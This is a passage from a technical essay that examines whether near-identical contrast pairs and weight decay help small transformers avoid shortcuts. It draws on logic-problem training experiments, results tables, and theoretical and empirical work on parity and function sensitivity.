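Contrast pairs are also unusually close together. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between images with different labels in four standard datasets, using the largest change in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, so a Lipschitz constant of about 9.4 would be enough to separate the classes. Yang and colleagues concluded that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and insensitive to small changes. This relies on the gap between classes, which contrast pairs are designed to remove.

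Tramèr and colleagues tested an image classifier built to resist changes up to a set size. They used images that had been edited within that limit so that people would label them differently. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images edited by an automated method and 12% of those edited by hand. Its insensitivity didn't come from a weight penalty, but one would expect similar errors if a penalty made a model ignore small differences.

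### Depth makes amplification cheaper

A network with several layers can amplify a difference a little at a time. If eight layers each multiply the rule count by the same factor, a factor of about 1.59 is enough to multiply it by 40 overall. The squared weights then add up to about 20 instead of 1,600, and the penalty in the worked example falls from 80 to about 1.

Transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. In the same toy chain, a factor of 1.59 needs a weight of only 0.59, because the connection supplies the 1. The total penalty is about 0.14 and the loss about 0.31, so the objective is 0.45, which is better than the 0.69 from not separating the pair. With eight layers, the shortcut therefore improves the objective at a penalty strength that ruled it out for a single layer. A structural feature that is already available would still incur a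 lower penalty, since it needs no amplification, but the gap is now much smaller.

Weight size is still related to sensitivity in deep networks. In theoretical models of networks with random weights, each layer multiplies the small distance between two inputs by some factor. According to *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026), the distance shrinks from layer to layer (a factor below one) when the weights vary little and grows (a factor above one) when they vary a lot, with a critical line in between. The factor compounds, so a modest change in the weights can make a large difference after many layers. However, these models describe networks before training, and a trained network can amplify some differences while suppressing others.

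*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in trained language models, whose early layers either rapidly amplified tiny disturbances or wiped them out. The disturbances were about the size of rounding errors, far smaller than the difference made by changing a premise. The result suggests that a lack of amplification isn't the main obstacle for such models, and that the hard part may be learning which differences to amplify.

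Standard attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so no single number calculated from the weights limits how strongly it can react to an edit. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the available bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the input vectors. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a bound that holds only near a given input.

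*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) modified the architecture to give it a finite Lipschitz bound, then restricted the weights throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unrestricted baseline. Matching the baseline required letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

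The drop to 21.2% is some evidence that predicting text well requires reacting strongly to small differences, although the restrictions may have hurt the model in other ways. A bound of this type can reveal little about actual behaviour. The figure of 10²⁶⁴ combines worst cases across all the layers, but the largest internal value in that model on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

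Newhouse and colleagues also compared two simple image classifiers that both reached about 45% accuracy. The one trained with AdamW and ordinary weight decay had a Lipschitz bound of 7,619. The other, trained with a different optimiser and a direct cap on the weights, had a bound of 15. The first bound was therefore about 500 times higher than that accuracy required, which makes it doubtful that ordinary weight decay does much to prevent a model from learning steep functions.

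### Normalisation and AdamW

Modern networks rescale their internal vectors to a standard size. RMSNorm, which Vompa and Tammet use, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by learned factors called gains. The division cancels any rescaling of a weight matrix whose output goes directly into RMSNorm.

*Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) shows that in the ideal case, where only the direction of the weight vector affects the output, weight decay shortens the vector without turning it. Decay therefore doesn't directly make the function simpler or less steep. Li trained a two-layer transformer with normalised attention on 40% of the possible sums in addition modulo 97. After 3,000 steps, accuracy on new sums was below 50% with ordinary decay, but above 95% with an alternative that removes the weaker directions in each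 weight matrix. This is a preliminary result on one small task, and Li notes that ordinary decay can still have indirect effects in practice.

Weight decay also affects step size indirectly. As the weights shrink, an update of the same size changes their direction more. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) found that this explained nearly all the benefit of decay in image networks with batch normalisation, an older rescaling method. However, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, proved that halving such weights makes the loss surface at least four times as sharply curved along them, and they observed sudden jumps in the training loss when decay was strong. Small weights can therefore accompany unstable training without making the function any smoother.

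Practical transformers are only partly insensitive to the scale of their weights. Vompa and Tammet's model applies normalisation before each attention block, so the scale of the matrices inside the block still affects how sharply attention focuses. The gains also affect the output directly, and Vompa and Tammet apply weight decay to them, which they found essential for training. Weight size is therefore still somewhat related to the function their model computes, but not as simply as in the bound.

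If AdamW converges, it limits the largest weight instead of penalising the norm. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* puts this limit at 1/λ when every step trains on the full dataset. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) derives a similar limit but notes that convergence remains unproved.

Vompa and Tammet use λ = 0.1, so the limit on each weight would be 10. If no weight exceeds M, then |w·Δφ| is at most M times the sum of the absolute differences, so M must be at least 2 divided by that sum. A single rule count that differs by 0.05 would need a weight of 40, which is over the limit, but four statistics that each differ by 0.05 would need weights of only 10, which is within it. A network with 256-dimensional internal vectors can easily store the same count several times, so a limit on individual weights is a weak defence against shortcuts.

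The actual weights may be far below this limit, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the data. *Learnable Multipliers* (Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues, 2026) reports that random noise in the gradients makes weight matrices grow while decay shrinks them, so the norm settles roughly in proportion to the square root of the ratio of the learning rate to λ. In experiments on a language model's final layer, the norm of the weight matrix under strong decay followed the same path as in a simulation with purely random gradients. Learned multipliers, including RMSNorm gains, then adjusted the scale of the output.

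The one exception came when they removed the multipliers and chose settings that favoured very small weights. The need for larger outputs then pushed the norm above its expected level, and the model's loss was worse. This resembles the conflict that Vompa and Tammet describe, but it arose only when the layer had no other way to increase its output. In ordinary training, difficult pairs might have little visible effect on the norm of the weight matrices.

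Weight decay may still help with contrast pairs by changing what a network represents. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay. With more decay, a linear classifier generally predicted the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the model's internal vectors. Vompa and Tammet want this kind of representation, in which a simple classifier suffices. But reviews with opposite sentiments usually differ in many words, so it is uncertain whether decay also helps a model separate two problems that differ in a single rule.

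## What training on the logic pairs did to accuracy

The bound on ‖w‖ applies to linear classifiers, so finding out whether near-identical pairs make a transformer reason better requires training one. Vompa and Tammet trained small transformers on RP problems, with and without edited copies of those problems, and tested the models on LP problems, where many of RP's shortcuts fail.

### The design

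The standard model has 8 layers and about 2.2 million parameters. Its training problems have at most 30 statements and a logical depth of at most 6. The tests use RP, LP and LP*, and include problems beyond the training range, with up to 60 statements and a depth of up to 12. Within the training range, guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

Vompa and Tammet switched four components on and off in all 16 combinations. These included r2, which adds an edited copy of every training problem, and the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. The feed-forward layers made no consistent difference to accuracy, and the count of 2.2 million parameters excludes them.

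A standard language model processes text from left to right, so it cannot use later facts or rules when it processes a rule. With the bidirectional mask, the model can use the whole problem when it processes each part.

The corrective objective trains one model to produce two outputs for each problem, a direct answer and a chain of thought that writes out each deduction. Both outputs can draw on the problem but not on each other, so the model can't copy the direct answer from the written steps. Learning to write single deductions is meant to help the model make them internally too. Vompa and Tammet put both outputs in one sequence and warn that training on them as separate examples causes interference. In their comparison, however, the separate format did almost as well, scoring 85.3% on LP against 85.7% for the single sequence. The benefit seems to come from training on both outputs, whatever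 the format.

### Average effects

This table gives r2's average effect on accuracy, in percentage points, for problems with up to 30 statements:

| | LP, depth 0–6 | LP, depth 7–12 | LP*, depth 0–6 | RP, depth 0–6 | RP, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with corrective objective | 7.1 ± 3.0 | 9.2 ± 2.3 | 2.5 ± 3.0 | −0.5 ± 1.2 | −2.1 ± 1.1 |
| Direct, without it | −0.6 ± 7.8 | 2.2 ± 2.0 | −10.9 ± 14.0 | −27.5 ± 14.6 | −23.0 ± 11.9 |
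| Chain of thought | 3.7 ± 4.3 | 7.1 ± 7.0 | 1.0 ± 2.3 | 0.5 ± 1.4 | 3.8 ± 3.3 |

The number after ± is the standard deviation of the effect across combinations of the other components, four in each direct row and eight in the chain-of-thought row. Each combination ran only once, so these figures don't show how much a result would vary between repeated training runs.

With the corrective objective, r2 raised accuracy on LP as intended, by 4.7 to 11.4 points across all four combinations, and barely changed accuracy on RP within the trained depth. Beyond the trained depth, the gain on LP was larger, but accuracy was still poor, rising from 48.5–55.4% without r2 to 56.5–62.7% with it.

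The gain on the hardest LP problems, with up to 60 statements and depths of 7 to 12, probably has little to do with reasoning. It averaged 7.8 points with or without the corrective objective. Without r2, all eight direct models scored between 45% and 48% on these problems. With r2, they scored between 52% and 56%, including three models that had failed to learn even the RP problems. A model that has learned nothing can gain 7.8 points here only because it has stopped following regularities that predict the wrong answer.

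For chain of thought, much of the average gain of 3.7 points on LP comes from the plain model, with no other components, which went from 81.1% to 94.5%. In the other seven combinations, the change ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points and averaged 2.3. These models already scored between 83% and 95% without r2, so they had less to gain, and none of them collapsed.

### Why some models stopped learning

The fall of 27.5 points on RP is an average over two very different outcomes, as the individual runs make clear. These are the direct-prediction accuracies for problems within the training range:

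| Other components | RP without r2 | RP with r2 | LP without r2 | LP with r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| Feed-forward | 87.6 | 53.9 | 56.8 | 54.2 |
| Mask | 89.2 | 83.3 | 56.8 | 65.6 |
| Mask, feed-forward | 91.8 | 53.6 | 62.3 | 52.4 |
| Corrective | 92.6 | 93.0 | 66.3 | 77.7 |
| Corrective, feed-forward | 91.2 | 88.9 | 64.1 | 71.2 |
| Corrective, mask | 98.4 | 98.4 | 81.0 | 85.7 |
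| Corrective, mask, feed-forward | 98.7 | 98.6 | 81.4 | 86.7 |

Without r2, the plain model scored 87.9% on RP but only 56.8% on LP, much like the BERT models of Zhang and colleagues. With r2, its accuracy fell to 55.7% on RP and stayed about the same on LP, so it mostly lost an ability that had never transferred to LP.

Three of the four models without the corrective objective ended up near chance on RP. The fourth, which had the mask but no feed-forward layers, reached 83.3% and gained 8.8 points on LP, about as much as the models with the corrective objective gained. So r2 seems to improve transfer when training succeeds, but it makes training more likely to fail.

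Vompa and Tammet suggest that if a model can reduce its loss only through spurious correlations, removing them leaves it with no viable learning signal. The data do contain something to learn, since the model with the mask learned from the same problems, but it is likely that a network starting from random weights often fails to find it. Forward chaining helps only once several deductions work together, whereas counting rules helps a little from the first step of training.

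Luck seems to play a large part. With the mask and r2 but no corrective objective, models with 8, 16 and 32 layers scored 83.3%, 52.3% and 82.7% on RP, so size alone can't explain the 16-layer model's failure. Vompa and Tammet also trained 4-layer models of this kind from three random starting points. On RP problems of depth 2, their accuracy averaged 71.7% with a standard deviation of 19.5 points. Two runs at about 83% and one at chance would give those figures. With the corrective objective, the average was 92.1% and the standard deviation only 1.0 points.

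Averaged over the rows of the table, the corrective objective adds about 33 points to RP accuracy with r2 but only 6 without it. A plausible reason is that written steps give the model something easier to learn first. The model can reduce its loss by getting one deduction right, such as deriving C from A and B, long before it can complete a proof.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) provides independent evidence, from a simpler task, that removing a shortcut can stop a model from learning. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest integer was odd or even. The researchers varied how often this shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the models on problems where it was always wrong.

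When the shortcut was right half the time, and so carried no information, none of 30 transformers with two layers and two attention heads ever got the whole test set right. When it was right 90% of the time, 23 of the 30 did. Chou and Hoang think the models learn the shortcut quickly, and then the examples it fits have almost no loss and the exceptions dominate training. At the end of training, the exceptions produced gradients about 17 times as large as the other examples.

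A shortcut can also prevent a model from succeeding. In the same experiment, one-layer transformers with one head succeeded in 10 of 30 runs when the shortcut was useless and in none when it was right 90% of the time. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a two-layer network learning exclusive-or (whether exactly one of two inputs is true), where the spurious feature eventually suppresses the true one.

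The direct-only logic models without r2 look more like these trapped networks, because they did well on RP but never got above 62.3% on LP. They didn't learn forward chaining when the shortcuts were available, and usually found no working method when the shortcuts were removed. They needed other guidance, which the written steps supplied.

### The control for extra data

Adding a copy of every problem doubles the training set, so r2 might help simply by providing more data. To check this, Vompa and Tammet kept only half of the original problems and added one copy of each, which brought the total back to 700,000. They trained every version from the same three random starting points, with the mask and the corrective objective switched on. The accuracies on LP problems with up to 30 statements were:

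| | Depth 0–6 | Depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, originals only | 76.9 ± 5.8 | 54.5 ± 0.8 |
| Direct, half the originals plus copies | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 61.9 ± 2.2 |
| Direct, all originals plus copies | 85.2 ± 0.7 | 58.3 ± 4.2 |
| Chain of thought, originals only | 91.4 ± 4.7 | 71.8 ± 5.5 |
| Chain of thought, half the originals plus copies | 93.7 ± 1.3 | 77.9 ± 4.1 |
| Chain of thought, all originals plus copies | 96.4 ± 1.0 | 82.9 ± 3.8 |

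For direct prediction, the smaller dataset with copies gave the whole benefit, so the amount of data doesn't explain the improvement. For chain of thought, the same dataset gave only about half the benefit, and the extra data may account for the rest.

Three runs are few for differences of this size. The 8.2-point gain in direct prediction has a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the three starting points and does not pass the paper's one-sided significance test. The 7.4-point gain at greater depths does pass, because it varied less (a standard deviation of 2.7 points). At the trained depths, the accuracy of the models without copies had a standard deviation of 5.8 points, which is more than the 4.7 points r2 added in the matching pair of single runs (from 81.0% to 85.7%). More runs might therefore change the estimate considerably, though a positive effect seems likely because r2 also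 helped in the other three combinations.

The control does not show whether the copies help through decorrelation or because the examples in each pair are close together. Only the closeness is relevant to the argument about weight norms.

### Changes in the written deductions

A model can reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning, so Vompa and Tammet also examined the chains of thought that RP-trained models wrote for LP problems. They counted hallucinated deductions, in which the model derives a statement that doesn't follow, and missed deductions, in which it fails to derive one that does.

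Without r2, hallucinated deductions were the more common of the two kinds of error, even with the bidirectional mask, which reduced both. Adding r2 reduced the hallucinations, making the two kinds about equally common.

This fits how r2 changes the data. In ordinary RP problems, a statement that is the conclusion of many rules is usually provable, so a model might learn to derive such statements without checking every premise. The copies include problems where the query is the conclusion of many rules but none of them applies. Training on these copies may teach chain-of-thought models to check the premises, although the error counts alone can't show that it does.

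### What the runs show about weight norms

Weight decay was 0.1 for all of these accuracy results. Vompa and Tammet changed it in one separate experiment, and only for the RMSNorm gains. A chain-of-thought model scored 96.8% and 99.8% on two test sets with decay on the gains, while the same kind of model scored 52.4% and 54.8% without it. Every other model without it was also near chance.

Every model in the experiment trained on pairs. Without a comparison model trained only on the original problems, we can't tell whether the pairs had anything to do with the failure, so the models' need for weight decay doesn't clearly support the norm argument.

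Vompa and Tammet describe a failure to converge, which means that the models didn't learn the training task, with or without shortcuts. This also doesn't fit the idea that weight decay works by penalising shortcuts, because a model without it should then find the shortcuts, fit its training data and do badly on LP. Chain-of-thought models failed as well, although they had no such trouble with r2 in the other experiments.

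An 8-layer transformer without feed-forward layers also has only about 2,300 gains, or 0.1% of its parameters. The large weight matrices kept their decay throughout the experiment.

Vompa and Tammet offer a different explanation. Many gains in their trained models are close to zero, which would suppress some dimensions of the internal vectors and so reduce interference between the features stored there. They note that this is only a correlation.

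Alternatively, decay on the gains may steady the training. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) recommends decaying such gains in language models when a linear transformation directly follows them, as it does in the Llama design that the logic models use. In that case, decay limits how sharply the loss surface curves, which can make training faster and more stable. The logic models started with a learning rate of 0.01, ten times the rate in Chou and Hoang's experiments, so their training could well have been unstable.

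Other models train well without decaying their gains. The recipe in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, applies weight decay to everything except biases and RMSNorm gains. The logic models must therefore need gain decay because of something particular to their task or settings. The cause could be the pairs, but it could also be the learning rate or the small size of the network.

The paper doesn't report weight norms or compare different decay strengths with and without pairs. Its accuracy results are reasonable evidence that r2 improves transfer under the right conditions, but they don't test the proposed mechanism.

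### An experiment that would test the mechanism

A proper test would vary the pairs and the weight decay independently. It would need three training sets of equal size:

- The original RP problems alone.
- Half of the originals, each with its own edited copy.
- The same half of the originals, with copies made from the other half.

The second and third sets would have nearly the same correlations between superficial features and the label, but only the second would contain near-collisions. Comparing them would therefore separate the effect of closeness from the effect of decorrelation, which the existing control can't do.

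Each set would then need training runs at several decay strengths, such as 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3. Only the decay on the weight matrices should vary. Decay on the gains should stay at 0.1 and the corrective objective should stay on, because the models need both to train. Five starting points for each condition would make 60 runs. With 8-layer models, these would take about as much computation as training four 128-layer models, and Vompa and Tammet have already trained one model of that depth.

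If the norm argument is right, the true pairs should give higher LP accuracy than the mismatched copies, and their advantage should grow with decay strength, at least until decay becomes strong enough to disrupt learning. With little decay, models trained on true pairs should have larger weights and react more to irrelevant changes, such as an extra rule that can never apply. If decorrelation alone explains the effect, the true pairs and the mismatched copies should give similar results at every decay strength.

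The trend as weight decay varies would be more informative than the result at zero decay. Gradient descent can favour small norms by itself, so finding that the pairs still helped without any decay wouldn't refute the norm argument.

Similar experiments on other tasks suggest measuring each layer's norm separately and testing throughout training. Li and colleagues tracked each layer's norm while training networks with normalisation. Sudden jumps in the loss disappeared when they applied decay only to the output layer, so a single norm for the whole network could miss the relevant change. Chou and Hoang compared decay strengths of 0.1 and 0.4. At 0.4, 21 of 30 transformers still solved their whole test set at some point, but 15 of those later went back to the shortcut.

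It would also help to distinguish what a network represents from what its last layer uses. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) makes this distinction for image classifiers and reports that, on two datasets, strong weight decay made the last layer rely less on spurious features but didn't improve the features the network had learned. In the logic models, one could train a new final classifier on the internal vectors and see whether it separates the pairs any better.

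The outcome is hard to predict. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) tested a linear model trained with AdamW and found that light weight decay changed little, while heavy weight decay lowered test accuracy by increasing the model's reliance on a shortcut.

### Deeper models and the limits of the evidence

More layers improved direct prediction far more than r2 did. With r2, the mask and the corrective objective all enabled, going from 8 to 128 layers raised accuracy on LP from 85.7% to 100.0% on problems of the depths used in training, and from 62.7% to 93.2% on deeper ones. Chain of thought still did better on the deeper problems, at 98.3%. Without the corrective objective, adding layers did not improve accuracy.

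Problems with more reasoning steps should need deeper models. Yao, Du and colleagues, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that the number of layers a model needs to answer directly grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the training data it needs grows exponentially. But on LP, direct prediction took 48 layers to reliably match chain of thought on problems that need at most six rounds of forward chaining, so these models are far from implementing the algorithm efficiently. All the deep models were trained on pairs, so we don't know whether a 128-layer model would need them.

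The setting is also much simpler than ordinary language. The problems are synthetic, and every token is tagged with its role, such as fact, premise, conclusion or query, so the models don't have to work out sentence structure. The models are tiny by current standards, and most tasks people care about lack the kind of solver that r2 needs. Having a model write out its reasoning is an easier remedy for logic problems like these. Qwen 3, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, scored above 90% on both RP and LP this way, without special training on either.

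The most surprising omission is pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model answers both members correctly, since r2 produces exactly the pairs needed to measure it. If a model gets 85.7% of the problems right in a test set made up of pairs, its pair accuracy could be anywhere from 71.4% to 85.7%.

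## Parity: a task in which every one-symbol edit flips the label

In the parity task, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer is "yes" if the number of ones is even. Changing any one symbol changes that number by one, so it always flips the answer. For example, 11010 has three ones, so its answer is "no". Its five neighbours (01010, 10010, 11110, 11000 and 11011) have two or four ones, so their answer is "yes". Finding an edit that flips the answer therefore doesn't require a search, as it does with the r2 heuristic for logic problems.

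Each string of n symbols therefore belongs to n contrast pairs. That makes n·2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs in total, or 80 for strings of five symbols and over ten million for strings of twenty. If all strings are equally likely, parity also has no partial shortcuts. Knowing every symbol but one leaves both labels equally likely, so no feature that ignores even one symbol correlates with the label.

### Average sensitivity

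The sensitivity of a function f on a string x, written s(x, f), is the number of one-symbol edits that change the function's output. The average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ strings of length n:

as_n(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ s(x, f)

On 11010, parity has a sensitivity of 5, which is higher than that of two other functions, majority and first-bit. Majority, which answers "yes" if more than half of the symbols are ones, has a sensitivity of 3, because changing any of the three ones flips its answer but changing a zero doesn't. First-bit, which answers "yes" if the first symbol is a one, has a sensitivity of 1.

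For five symbols, majority has an average sensitivity of 60/32, or about 1.9. Of the 32 strings, the 20 with two or three ones each have a sensitivity of 3, and the other 12 have a sensitivity of 0.

| Function | Sensitivity on 11010 | Average, 5 symbols | Average, 101 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 5 | 5 | 101 |
| Majority | 3 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| First-bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Majority's average sensitivity grows in proportion to √n, because the ones and zeros in a long string are rarely close enough to a tie for changing one symbol to flip the label.

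*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) uses average sensitivity to explain why transformers have trouble learning parity even though they can compute it in principle. David Chiang and Peter Cholak had already built a transformer by hand that computes parity, but such a solution is very hard to find by training, and transformers that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes one symbol at a time, learn parity easily.

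### Large weights or large amplification

Attention combines information from different positions by taking a weighted average. If it averages evenly over all n symbols in the string, changing one symbol moves the average by only 1/n.

Suppose a network first computes the share of ones in this way. The right answer is "yes" at a share of 0, "no" at 1/n, "yes" at 2/n, and so on. To output +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the next layer must turn each step of 1/n into a change of 2, which is a slope of 2n. For 30 symbols the slope is 60, and it must reverse direction at every step. The linear bound ‖w‖ ≥ ε/‖Δφ‖ arises for the same reason, because a small difference needs a large multiplier. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which transformers solved parity by using a feed-forward layer to memorise which counts are even. It argues that such functions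 need larger norms and make the loss surface more sharply curved.

Layer normalisation offers another way to magnify the difference. It subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and then multiplies them by

1/√(σ² + ε)

where σ is the standard deviation of the entries and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the entries are nearly equal, with σ = 0.01, this multiplies the differences between them by about 100. Hahn and Rofin define Blowup(x) by taking the largest such factor in each layer, adding 1, and multiplying the results for all the layers together. Their Corollary 5 is

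C · E[Blowup(x)²] ≥ as_n(f)/√(n log n) − H/n

Here E is the average over all strings of length n, and H is the number of attention heads (parallel attention operations) in a layer. C increases with the size of the weights, and exponentially with the size of the matrices that control attention after the first layer. A transformer that computes a highly sensitive function must therefore have large weights, large amplification inside layer normalisation, or both.

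As strings grow from 100 to 10,000 symbols, the main term on the right rises from 4.7 to 33 for parity, while for majority and first-bit it is below 1 and falls. Only parity therefore needs increasing weight or amplification as strings get longer.

The growth rate is more informative than the exact values. The definition of C includes fixed factors of 25 and 150, and its other factors are at least 1, so C is at least 3,750 for any network. The inequality therefore rules nothing out for parity on strings shorter than about 270 million symbols. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same trade-off appears at ordinary lengths.

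### Why the solutions are isolated

Theorem 6 concerns what happens when a trained network's weights change slightly. Let T_θ be a transformer with weights θ, and let Δ be a random change to the weights with total length ρ. The sharpness is the average squared change in the output:

S(ρ, n) = E[(T_θ₊Δ(x) − T_θ(x))²]

Suppose the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the vectors have more than 12 times as many entries, d, as the network has layers, L. Hahn and Rofin prove that

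lim (ρ→0) lim inf (n→∞) S(ρ, n) ≥ lim inf (n→∞) as_n(T_θ)/2n − L·exp(−Ω(d))

The "lim inf" is the lowest level a quantity keeps returning to as n grows. The last term shrinks exponentially as the vectors get wider. If every output is exactly +1 or −1, the 2 in the denominator disappears.

For parity, as_n/n is always 1, so the bound on the average squared change is close to 1 in a wide network. The average squared change would be 1 if the altered network output 0 for every string, which carries no information about the answer. Any change to the weights, however small, can therefore ruin the output when the strings are long enough. For majority and first-bit, as_n/n goes to zero, so the theorem does not imply this fragility.

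The proof uses the fact that a vector is amplified strongly only if its entries are almost equal. If σ is 0.001, the factor is about 1,000. Changing the entries at random by about 0.01 typically raises σ to about 0.01 and so cuts the factor to about 100. The network then loses much of its sensitivity, and a function with low sensitivity can't agree closely with parity.

A single edit can also flip the label in the majority task, but only for strings near a tie, which are also the only ones affected by a small shift in the threshold. Among strings of 101 symbols, about 16% are one edit away from a different majority label, compared with 100% for parity.

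### Sharpness in trained networks

To test these predictions, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers on parity, majority, first-bit and the mean of the symbols. They trained each network on one function at one length, from 4 to 30 symbols, and repeated each setting with ten random initialisations. They then added small random noise to the weights and measured the change in output.

Sharpness rose by about 0.05 per extra symbol for parity and by 0.0018 for majority, and hardly changed for the other two functions. At about 30 symbols, parity was approaching the theoretical limit of 1, so the effect appears at far shorter lengths than Corollary 5 guarantees. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that didn't fit the function, so these results describe the solutions that training found but don't measure how often it found one.

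Hahn and Rofin also assigned random labels to all 1,024 strings of ten symbols, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and had the transformers label every string. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, especially with less training data, which means the models too often gave the same label to strings that differed by one symbol. Contrast pairs test for this kind of excess invariance, which arose here even though the data contained no shortcut.

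### What weight decay does to a parity network

Hahn and Rofin next varied the learning rate and the weight decay, the latter between 0 and 0.4, and found that larger weights and amplification could substitute for each other. Networks with smaller norms had more amplification, and the logarithm of the amplification fell roughly linearly as the norm increased. At 5 symbols, this trade-off was similar for parity and the other functions. At 10, 15 and 20 symbols, parity networks needed a larger norm than the others for the same amplification, or more amplification for the same norm.

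In training on strings of 25 symbols, the loss fell suddenly to almost zero. Sharpness jumped at the same moment, and amplification also made a small jump. After the network had fitted parity, weight decay kept reducing the weight norm, and amplification rose exponentially. The network still computed parity, and its sharpness stayed about the same.

So the solution survived the norm penalty, but relied less on large weights and more on layer normalisation. Part of this trade-off arises because normalisation cancels any rescaling of its input. That probably explains why the trade-off appeared for all four functions, although only parity's depended on length.

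Weight decay didn't make the solutions flatter either. In runs of 100,000 steps, networks without decay eventually became less sharp than those with it, but were still much sharper than networks trained on the less sensitive functions.

This is a problem for the argument that decay discourages shortcuts, because a network with layer normalisation can magnify a small difference without adding to the penalty. If a parity solution can survive decay in this way, a shortcut that depends on tiny differences in φ might survive too, although nobody seems to have tested that.

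The effect of weight decay also depends on which weights it shrinks. Shrinking a matrix before normalisation raises the amplification factor, while shrinking the gains reduces the output. Vompa and Tammet found that their logic models needed decay on the gains, so their result isn't an example of the trade-off in parity networks.

### A contrast pair for every input

First-bit also has a contrast pair for every input, since changing the first symbol always flips the answer. If we paired each string with one edited copy, the parity and first-bit datasets would look similar, with one changed symbol and opposite labels in every pair. Yet transformers learn first-bit easily, because attention can put nearly all its weight on the first position, so the other symbols don't dilute the difference between the two strings.

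For an input of n symbols, n different one-symbol edits flip the label in parity, but only one does in first-bit. Both tasks have contrast pairs with opposite labels, so having such pairs doesn't by itself imply high average sensitivity.

The logic problems seem closer to first-bit in this respect. In the earlier worked example, with two facts and five rules, deleting either fact or any of the first three rules makes the query unprovable, so five of the seven possible deletions flip the label. If we add 30 rules about unrelated statements, only five of 37 do. The facts and rules that matter vary between problems, so a model can't just attend to a fixed position. But having an edited copy with the opposite label doesn't make provability as sensitive as parity. These counts cover only deletions from provable problems, and adding a rule can flip an unprovable problem in many ways.

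Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee easy learning either. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested seven theories of what transformers can do against training results. The sensitivity theory applied to nine of the tasks and correctly classified six as easy or hard for small transformers. It classed the other three as easy, but the transformers failed to learn them. The transformers did learn sparse parity, the parity of a few fixed positions in a longer string, whose average sensitivity is just the number of those positions. But at each length of 64 symbols or more, at most one of 25 runs succeeded.

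The path-star task, a graph puzzle, gives further reason for caution. Several paths lead away from a start node, and the model must write out the one that ends at a given target. Changing the target changes the answer, and one conjecture was that this dependence on a single token makes the task hard. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) found little evidence for this. The main problem was that training gave the model the correct earlier nodes on the path, so it could predict each following node by looking up one edge. Hiding some of those nodes made small versions of the task learnable, because the model then had to practise parts of the search.

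For extremely long strings, however, having a contrast pair for every input does matter. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) studied how sensitivity varies across strings, not just its average. They proved that once strings are long enough, almost every transformer with randomly chosen weights has many strings of sensitivity zero, which belong to no contrast pair. Parity and first-bit have no such strings, so the weights that compute either function at all lengths take up zero volume in weight space. Majority has exponentially many, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that its solutions take up a positive volume.

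In Kövér and colleagues' experiments, transformers reliably learned first-bit at moderate lengths, so this limit can lie well beyond those lengths. The theorem guarantees at least N^((D−1)/2L − 5) strings of sensitivity zero, where N is the string length, D the width and L the number of layers. For a width of 128 and two layers, this exceeds the total number of strings until N is about 206, so the guarantee can't apply to anything shorter. Kövér and colleagues call parity and first-bit provably unlearnable for long enough inputs, but their proof is for random weights, and training doesn't choose weights at random.

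### From the loss landscape to training

Hahn and Rofin likewise describe only the loss landscape, not the path training takes through it. A sharp minimum may be hard to find, but training can also be hard on a landscape with no obvious obstacles. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives an example using tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs two at a time in a tree. For these networks, parity has no spurious local minima of the smallest possible norm, but it can still be hard to learn.

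The theorems also cover only encoders, in which every position can use the whole string. Altabaa and colleagues trained decoders, which read from left to right, and these also failed on parity. With strings of eight symbols and 65,536 training examples, training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1%, although there are only 256 such strings and the models had seen many of them repeatedly. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is optimisation, and suspect that sensitivity comes closest to explaining it. However, Hahn and Rofin's encoders fit much longer strings, so the architecture or the training settings must also play a part.

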